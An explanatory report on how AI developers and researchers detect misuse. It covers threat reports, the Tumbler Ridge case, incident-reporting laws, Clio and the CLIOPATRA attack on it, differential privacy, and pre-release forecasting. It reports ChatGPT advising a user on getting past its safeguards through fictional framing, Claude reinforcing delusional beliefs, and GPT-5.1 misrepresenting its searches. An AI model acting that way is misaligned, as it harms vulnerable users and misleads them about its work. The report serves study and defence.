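Security companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as domain names and the digital fingerprints of files, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic's November report contained none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that it gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. A specialist who writes as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, objected that readers could verify very little of the report and couldn't even learn which tools the group had used. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out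 of existence.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack. But she asked for more detail on which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had needed to intervene, and how reliable Claude's work had been.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. This reasonably answers part of Beaumont's complaint, since those organisations could search their networks for the indicators. But the sharing didn't help anyone without an agreement, and Klein's reply didn't answer Easterly's questions.

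Outsiders also have little evidence for judging who was responsible. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security, but withheld some of the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use an American company's model, where it was likely to be caught, and wondered whether it had wanted to be seen. MITRE's catalogue entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes the attack to a "likely China nexus" actor, but it closely follows Anthropic's account and adds no independent confirmation. SC Media considered the technical scenario plausible and consistent with known attacks, but wanted more information on the attribution and the success rate. It also asked AI companies to explain how they decide which threats to make public.

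Anthropic's next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), was more specific. It included indicators of compromise and named individual pieces of malware. Such indicators may become less useful, though. In one case in the report, a Russian espionage group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

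### What the companies' threat reports count

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its reports are mostly case studies that describe what the accounts asked for and, where investigators could trace it, what happened to the output. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows a photograph of a data centre beside an AI-edited version posted on X by what was probably a fake account. The October 2025 report also compared attackers' behaviour with the ATT&CK catalogue, and critics of Anthropic noted this with approval. But OpenAI does not explain in detail how it first flags accounts.

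Some of OpenAI's investigations start with a lead from another company. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating the group after a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging company can see scammers approach their victims, whereas OpenAI may see only a request to write a friendly message.

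Google has a wider view than OpenAI or Anthropic because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines Mandiant's evidence with records of Gemini use and Google's other research. It names hacking groups and malware families, and lists their techniques in long tables. Google also says it disabled accounts, but not how many.

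Evidence from outside Gemini lets Google find misuse of models it doesn't run. In one case, its analysts obtained a script that criminals planned to use to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The script had textbook formatting, lengthy explanatory comments and an invented severity score, so the analysts were highly confident that an AI model had helped the criminals. They did not think the model was Gemini. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw, and may have prevented the attack.

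All three companies publish what they caught, but none of these reports gives the share of abuse that went undetected. OpenAI's 40 networks could be most of the networks abusing ChatGPT or a small fraction of them. Published case studies are even more selective, and Anthropic describes its own as its most notable cases, not typical misuse. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are only those for which Anthropic had enough detail. Between the first and second halves of their study, the share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues believe attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

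Measuring the miss rate directly would be difficult. In the invented example, the classifier missed five attackers, who were among 989,906 unflagged accounts. If reviewers picked 10,000 of those accounts at random and judged every one correctly, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding an attacker. A developer can instead set up test accounts that imitate attackers and count how many its systems catch, but this measures only detection of tricks the developer already knows.

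Attackers also use several companies' models, so one developer may see only a small part of an operation. OpenAI found that an influence operation, probably Russian, was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Another group, writing in Chinese, asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to automate more of the work.

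### Resold accounts and cheap models in late 2026

Monitoring accounts works best when each account belongs to one person or organisation. By May 2026, Google was seeing attackers use software and services that break this connection. One group linked to China used a program that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so many people can share them. Another tried a script that automatically registers premium accounts and then cancels them. Security Affairs reported that criminals also resell access through API keys stolen from businesses.

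Pooling makes flags and bans less useful. An attacker who sends 3,000 requests through 300 shared accounts leaves only ten on each, mixed with other people's requests. If the developer bans one of the accounts, the attacker loses very little, and the ban also affects other users, some of whom may only have wanted a cheap subscription. Google recommends that developers look for network addresses associated with the pooling services, which would let them investigate the reseller instead of one account at a time.

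On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted cyberattacks had increased. It had seen "a marked rise" since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used agent software that security testers had developed for their own work. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to such software being widely available, along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

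GTG-1002 needed skilled people to build its software, but Anthropic reported in September 2026 that anyone could now download programs that do much of what that software did. The company also found that the group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A developer may still be able to catch attackers who reach its model through a reseller, but not those who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

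The organisations under attack are more likely to notice it. The NCSC said that the new tools exploit familiar weaknesses and create a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so defenders can detect them easily. It added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, but warned that future tools might be harder to detect.

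## Tumbler Ridge: an account that was flagged and not reported to police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025.

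Anthropic's main difficulty with GTG-1002 was finding the attackers among its customers. OpenAI had already found Van Rootselaar through its monitoring, and its staff had read what she wrote. They then had to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

### The decision in June 2025

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but didn't refer her because, from what it could see at the time, there was no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

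*OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police* (Particle.news) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to notify the police after the suspect described gun violence in chats over several days. People now suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the suspect posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The British Columbia government alleges that the company's leadership refused that advice. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, so the dispute is mainly about how clear the warning was and who overruled whom.

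O'Leary's description of a later rule change suggests why the case did not meet OpenAI's criteria for reporting to police. The newer criteria recognize that someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date to ChatGPT. The old criteria presumably gave those details more weight, so a user could write about shootings for days without meeting them.

Fiction makes the judgment harder. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If she was already doing this by June 2025, reviewers may have read what looked like a violent story.

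### The second account

Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users did not detect her. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police. O'Leary did not explain how Van Rootselaar had avoided detection.

OpenAI had not connected the two accounts, so anyone reviewing the second would have started without knowing the history that had alarmed staff in June. Banning the first account created a risk that the user would move to one nobody was watching, as did Anthropic's early bans of GTG-1002's accounts.

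OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Particle.news notes that it also met with provincial officials the day after the attack and did not disclose the flagged chats. It isn't clear whether the people at that meeting knew about the chats.

### What OpenAI changed

Some of the changes began before the attack. O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, and that it would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account under the new protocol. If the new criteria were in use before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary does not mention such a review. When a developer lowers its threshold for referring accounts to police but does not review old cases, decisions it would no longer make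 remain in place.

After meeting Canadian ministers, the company promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the scores at which its automated systems flag violence. It also promised to direct users in distress to help in their own country or region.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April, describes the resulting procedure. Cases with signs of potentially serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is close to the threshold OpenAI applied in June 2025. The main difference is how much evidence reviewers need to decide that a case meets it.

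Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### Lawsuits and inquiries in late 2026

By November, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California, brought by victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the province. Thirty of them were filed together in September. Eby said they resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

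The province's case is based on OpenAI's decision not to call the police. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," its lawyers wrote in a filing quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involved local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI had made the decision in the United States.

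On 18 November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the cases. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, much as it protects books and video games, and that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police. The First Amendment argument mostly addresses what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, so the argument about duty matters more for the complaint that staff read her messages and did not report them.

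Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. McIntyre reports that OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Another weakness in the comparison is that OpenAI's reviewers, unlike a therapist, didn't know the user and couldn't ask follow-up questions, though they did have the exact text of the messages.

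Outsiders have had trouble judging the decision because OpenAI has resisted releasing the chats and refused to give them to the province. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June after OpenAI did not comply, and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

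On 3 December, the judge in California ordered most of the chat logs released on 8 December. She found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for it. The release will exclude conversations containing tactical advice on weapons or explosives. Those may include some of the most important evidence on whether the threat was credible, so the public may still be unable to check OpenAI's judgment fully. The judge described ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as central to the cases.

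British Columbia will also hold a coroner's inquest, a public inquiry with a jury that can recommend changes but does not decide who is liable. Jatinder Baidwan, the province's chief coroner, will set a date after the investigation phase. According to the Lethbridge Herald (2026), the inquest will consider how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police, and how mental health and public safety systems connect with firearms oversight. It may therefore help show what a call to the police in June could have achieved. But Baidwan has said he can't compel OpenAI to take part, according to Particle.news' *B.C. Orders Coroner’s Inquest Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting*.

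### How many people to report

Two months after the ban, people were criticizing OpenAI for reporting users to the police at all, though in hindsight the case for reporting this account looks overwhelming. The company had disclosed in an August 2025 blog post that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and might refer them to the police if the danger was imminent. Al-Sibai described the angry response in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

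Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 accounts a year reach OpenAI's reviewers because of violent content, and that five belong to people who will later attack someone. With a strict threshold, OpenAI reports 50 accounts to the police, including one future attacker's. With a looser threshold, it reports 1,000, including four future attackers'. The looser threshold therefore leads to reports on three more future attackers and 947 more people who would not have attacked anyone. If the police stop one of those three attackers, the change has prevented one attack.

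Many people would accept that trade if the attack were a school shooting and the police did no more than make a phone call. The trade looks worse if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, since the visit could cause harm. A reported person may also get a police record for writing a horror story. If the police receive too many weak tips, they may give less attention to the good ones. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on what the police do with a report, which an AI company can't control and may not know, especially in another country.

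The numbers would also change as people learned about the policy. Someone with violent thoughts but no plan might stop mentioning them to ChatGPT, which then couldn't suggest getting help, while people who did have a plan might switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Both effects would make OpenAI's flags less useful, but I know of no good measurement of either.

On the other hand, people planning violence rarely tell a chatbot their whole plan. A threshold that requires a named target will miss many of them, and two reviewers' worries may be as much evidence as a company ever gets. OpenAI partly conceded this when it changed its criteria. Tumbler Ridge alone isn't enough to determine how far the threshold should move, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the similar accounts its reviewers closed in 2025 belonged to people who committed no violence.

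A developer can also do more than ban an account without calling the police. OpenAI now says that in some sensitive cases it may contact others who are better placed to help. For a teenager, that might be a parent, but a parent may be one of the people in danger, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

### Self-harm flags in Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI's rules are different when users threaten only themselves. In 2025 it said that ChatGPT would direct these users to helplines and that the company would not report them to the police, out of respect for their privacy (The Mainstream, *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police*, 2025).

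OpenAI set out this policy in the same August post, which it published as the parents of Adam Raine were suing it. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April. His parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in its answer to the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms, and that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT.

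Both sides could be right about the numbers, because OpenAI is counting ChatGPT's replies as interventions, while the parents mean action by someone outside the conversation. By the parents' account, the flags never led to a human decision, whereas at Tumbler Ridge people read the messages and decided not to refer the case to the police. A lower threshold for calling the police would not have helped Raine, because OpenAI's policy was not to refer self-harm cases to them. He would have needed a different step after the flag, such as a human review or a message to his parents.

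### What the law requires developers to report

New laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to tell governments about certain incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how these laws define those incidents. The EU rules below come from its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

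| Rule | Events that count | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same definition as California's | 72 hours |
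| EU code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 10 days for a death |

Tumbler Ridge would not have qualified as a reportable incident in California or New York. Nobody stole a model or lost control of one. SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if the model contributes in certain ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon. The 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that already meet the definition of a reportable incident, so it does not create a general duty to warn the police about a dangerous user.

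The European definition is broader because it includes an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to a single death. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If the chatbot's advice helped her carry out the attack, a similar shooting in Europe might count. But the deaths were in Canada, so it is doubtful that they had to be reported to EU authorities. Even if they did, the deadline would have started after people had died. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the EU definition leaves out near misses, and in June 2025 there had been no harm to report.

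These rules do little to make developers look for incidents. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, although large developers must also publish how they identify and respond to incidents. The EU code goes further, as its signatories agree to check outside sources such as police and media reports, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them. None of the three rules requires a developer to read users' chats for signs of planned violence, or to call the police when it finds them.

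US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. A reporting rule is fairly easy to write for this material because an abusive image is usually evidence of a crime in itself, whereas a violent conversation is at most evidence of a crime that someone may commit later. For now, the court in California has to decide whether a company that has read such a conversation owes anything to the people who might be hurt.

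## Clio: studying conversations without people reading them

OpenAI's staff read Van Rootselaar's messages because an automated system had flagged them. Such a system finds only the harms its developer designed it to find. Reading chats at random might reveal harms nobody has thought of, but people send millions of messages a day, and many are too private for a stranger to read.

Anthropic described Clio in December 2024. Claude reads the conversations, and human analysts see only a map of the topics. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

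### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. To study general use, the team drew one million at random from a week in October 2024. For some other analyses, they sampled Claude's answers and then kept one per conversation, which favours long conversations because they contain more answers. Analysts can also narrow the sample. Before the 2024 US election, for example, they used a model to pick out conversations that touched on American politics.

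A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, then reads each conversation and extracts "facets", such as the user's request, the language, and how worrying the conversation is on a scale of 1 to 5. It is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user asked how to make a father in the game Minecraft. Clio summarized this as a request for help creating a father character with a particular add-on.

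Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters, where *k* can be in the thousands. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because abusers could use them to work out how much they could do before their conversations formed a separate cluster.

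A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbors. The Minecraft request ended up under "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". Claude then groups related clusters under broader headings, and repeats this until an analyst can start from a few dozen headings.

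To further protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. Claude also scores each description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (contains nothing identifying), and Clio removes those that score too low.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Nearly all of that pays for Haiku to read the conversations.

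### How well it works, and on whose conversations

To test Clio's accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, whereas random guessing would get 5%. On a similar set about harmful topics, it got 84%. In these tests the team gave Clio the broad categories to sort its clusters into, so the figures don't show how reliably it would discover a category nobody had named. When Clio invented its own categories, the results were sensible but less tidy. For example, many questions about geopolitics landed in a group that also covered troubleshooting technology.

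Staff also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes were in summaries of long conversations on several subjects, where Clio left out some of the subjects.

For the privacy audit, a Claude model scored the text at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person or a small group. About 1.5% of the summaries did, and none of the final cluster descriptions scored 3 or below. The paper's text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but one of its tables gives 25,000. The scoring model had been right 98% of the time on 1,237 test examples, though the team had made the private examples by inserting invented details into harmless descriptions. The audit is decent evidence that Clio rarely leaks identifying details by accident, but it did not test what happens when someone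 tries to make Clio leak them.

All the published results come from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, not the Team and Enterprise plans or the API. According to Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Clio* (2024), the company also runs the tool on some traffic from its own API for safety investigations, but excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention. Developers need other methods, such as encrypted monitoring, to check business data they have promised not to read.

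### Finding abuse and correcting classifiers

Anthropic removes some of the privacy protections when it uses Clio for safety. It drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. They can also read the conversations in a cluster that looks suspicious, so Clio's main use here is to help them choose which conversations to read.

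In September 2024, Clio found a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also found many accounts using one elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it grouped some requests that a search for matching text would have missed.

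Clio also helped when Anthropic didn't know what to expect. In October 2024, the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did this, and used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed that autumn was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the company's rules forbid.

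Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing classifiers. For each cluster, it compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with how worrying Claude rated them. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the team looked at the clusters where they didn't.

Some harmless clusters had high flag rates. Job seekers set off the classifiers by pasting in CVs full of personal information, programmers by asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players by discussing how much damage their characters could do. But the classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when users asked Claude to translate it, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

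This is a more efficient way to look for missed abuse than reading unflagged accounts at random. But the team assumed Claude's scores were correct when deciding which classifier results were wrong. On a sample of 200 conversations, Claude's rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers. If Claude and the classifiers missed the same harm, the team would not find it by comparing them.

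### What a minimum cluster size hides

Suppose Clio discards any cluster with fewer than 50 accounts. A woman asks Claude about a rare illness and mentions that she is the only teacher in her village. If she had a cluster to herself, a title like "Advise a village teacher with a rare illness" would identify her to anyone who knew the village. Clio would discard that cluster for being too small, so analysts wouldn't see the title. Alternatively, Clio might put her conversation in a large cluster about chronic illness, whose description wouldn't mention teachers.

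If a man asks Claude how to poison a relative, the same rule discards his cluster, or his request goes unnoticed in a large cluster about household chemicals. The sample would contain 50 such requests only if there were about 5,000 among all conversations. One person planning a murder won't send that many requests, though a spam network easily can.

Dropping the minimum, as Anthropic does for safety work, only partly solves this. The algorithm still puts every conversation in some cluster, and the cluster's title describes what most of its conversations have in common. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. That takes a classifier that scores each conversation separately, as OpenAI's classifier did with Van Rootselaar's conversations.

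### An attack on the summaries

A minimum cluster size protects someone only if the other accounts in the cluster belong to other people. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested what happens when an attacker supplies the rest of the cluster. They built their own copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus an invented medical chat, repeating the test for 100 such chats. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease by planting conversations and reading the resulting cluster descriptions.

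When Claude models ran the copy, the attacker confidently named the disease in 17% of cases and was right every time. If the attacker also guessed in the remaining cases, the best version of the attack got 39% right, compared with 22% for guessing from age, gender and symptom alone. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy running on Qwen models, for which Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions.

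Clio's final privacy check did not help. In a version of the test where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 descriptions revealed a disease, and the check passed all of them. It often gave them the highest score because they contained no names or places.

The attack gets harder as the sample grows. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Claude models ran the copy, the share of diseases they could confidently extract fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000. Anthropic has run Clio on a million or more conversations, and an attacker would also need the target's conversation to be in the sample. A 2% risk would still be serious for the people it affected.

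Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it let some outside researchers run studies with Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, and published cluster descriptions from the pilot. It reported that outside testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that their audit did not consider whether a researcher, or someone the researcher knows, might plant conversations before a study. Nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system, but wider access gives more people a chance to try it.

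### Differential privacy, and what it costs

Clio's protections depend on how well a model follows instructions, unlike differential privacy, which is a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy requires an analysis to include enough randomness that the published result would be nearly as likely if any one person's record were missing.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply the idea to chatbot conversations. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one conversation, and let *M* be the randomised procedure that produces the summaries. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

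Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Suppose that without the village teacher's conversation, there is a 1% chance that the summaries would mention a rare illness. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including her conversation can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, so anyone who sees the illness mentioned learns little about her. If ε is 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the guarantee is useless in this case.

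Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means. It adds random noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that seem too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, another model describes each cluster using only its most common keywords, so it has no private text to repeat.

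The ε values for these steps add up to about 17 in the loosest setting the team tested and about 5 in the strictest. Even at 5, one conversation could make a result 148 times as likely, although this is a worst case and the actual effect may be much smaller.

Urania's privacy protections made it much less useful. The team compared it with a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of chats. Urania covered 72% of the copy's topics at the loosest privacy setting but only 8% at the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the team couldn't tell which kinds of conversation were disappearing, which a developer looking for new forms of misuse would want to know.

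A language model choosing between the two sets of summaries still picked Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, possibly because they were broader. For example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that the lost detail would bother human judges more.

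Urania made the attack on Clio less reliable. Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Urania, tested it against the attack with ε set to 25, a very loose privacy setting. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, down from 100%. But Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so someone with ten conversations in the data gets much weaker protection.

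Google researchers now use the method, among others, to study image requests, which can include especially private material such as pictures of users' families (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private methods, notes that earlier work mostly publishes counts for one attribute at a time. An analyst might learn how many conversations are about medicine and how many are in Japanese, but not how many are both.

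Better methods may recover some of this detail, but they can't reveal the would-be poisoner under differential privacy, because it limits how much any one conversation can affect the result, whether the conversation is his or the teacher's.

### Harms in one conversation in a thousand

Aggregated analysis is better suited to harms that are rare in percentage terms but affect many people. Sharma and colleagues used Clio's methods to study 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They were looking for specific harms, such as distorted beliefs, so they first had Claude Haiku 4.5 screen out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each harm in the rest, from none to severe. Clustering showed what forms these problems took.

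In the sample, 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. That was enough to form clusters, but a harm that occurred once in a million conversations would have appeared only once or twice. In one cluster, Claude kept confirming users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, it wrote romantic messages word for word, and users repeatedly came back to ask what to say next. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

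These figures mostly measure risk. The team found signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since many people would never return to tell Claude what happened. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and privacy restrictions kept the team from following a user across conversations.

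OpenAI has used changes in users' moods to look for faults it didn't know about. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations for users who were becoming more upset, then assess whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In one, ChatGPT responded to an ambiguous request by writing a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

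A misuse classifier would probably not have flagged either, because the users hadn't asked for anything forbidden. But this method is weak at finding bad answers that users are happy with. A person whose delusions ChatGPT confirms, for example, may not seem upset.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has also used real conversations to test models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a conversation that a user had with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer. Other models then check the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. After release, the team runs the same checks on real traffic to see whether the test predicted the new model's behaviour.

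The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team removed names and other identifying details. It left out temporary chats, employees' chats, the Enterprise plan, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts are therefore most informative about ordinary consumer chats.

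The method could have caught "calculator hacking", a fault that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI had not been tracking this behaviour before the release, but the automated check picked it up when the team later applied the method to GPT-5.1. This is only modest evidence that the method would find other faults, because it was a single, fairly common fault that the team already knew about.

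The forecasts were good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The forecasts were less accurate about exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it.

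Using real conversations also makes tests harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use. When asked to classify the material, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as evaluations, but only about 5% of both the real traffic and the simulated answers.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents this as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models realistically. Rates predicted from WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those predicted from OpenAI's own data.

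Like Clio, this method can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a test on one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

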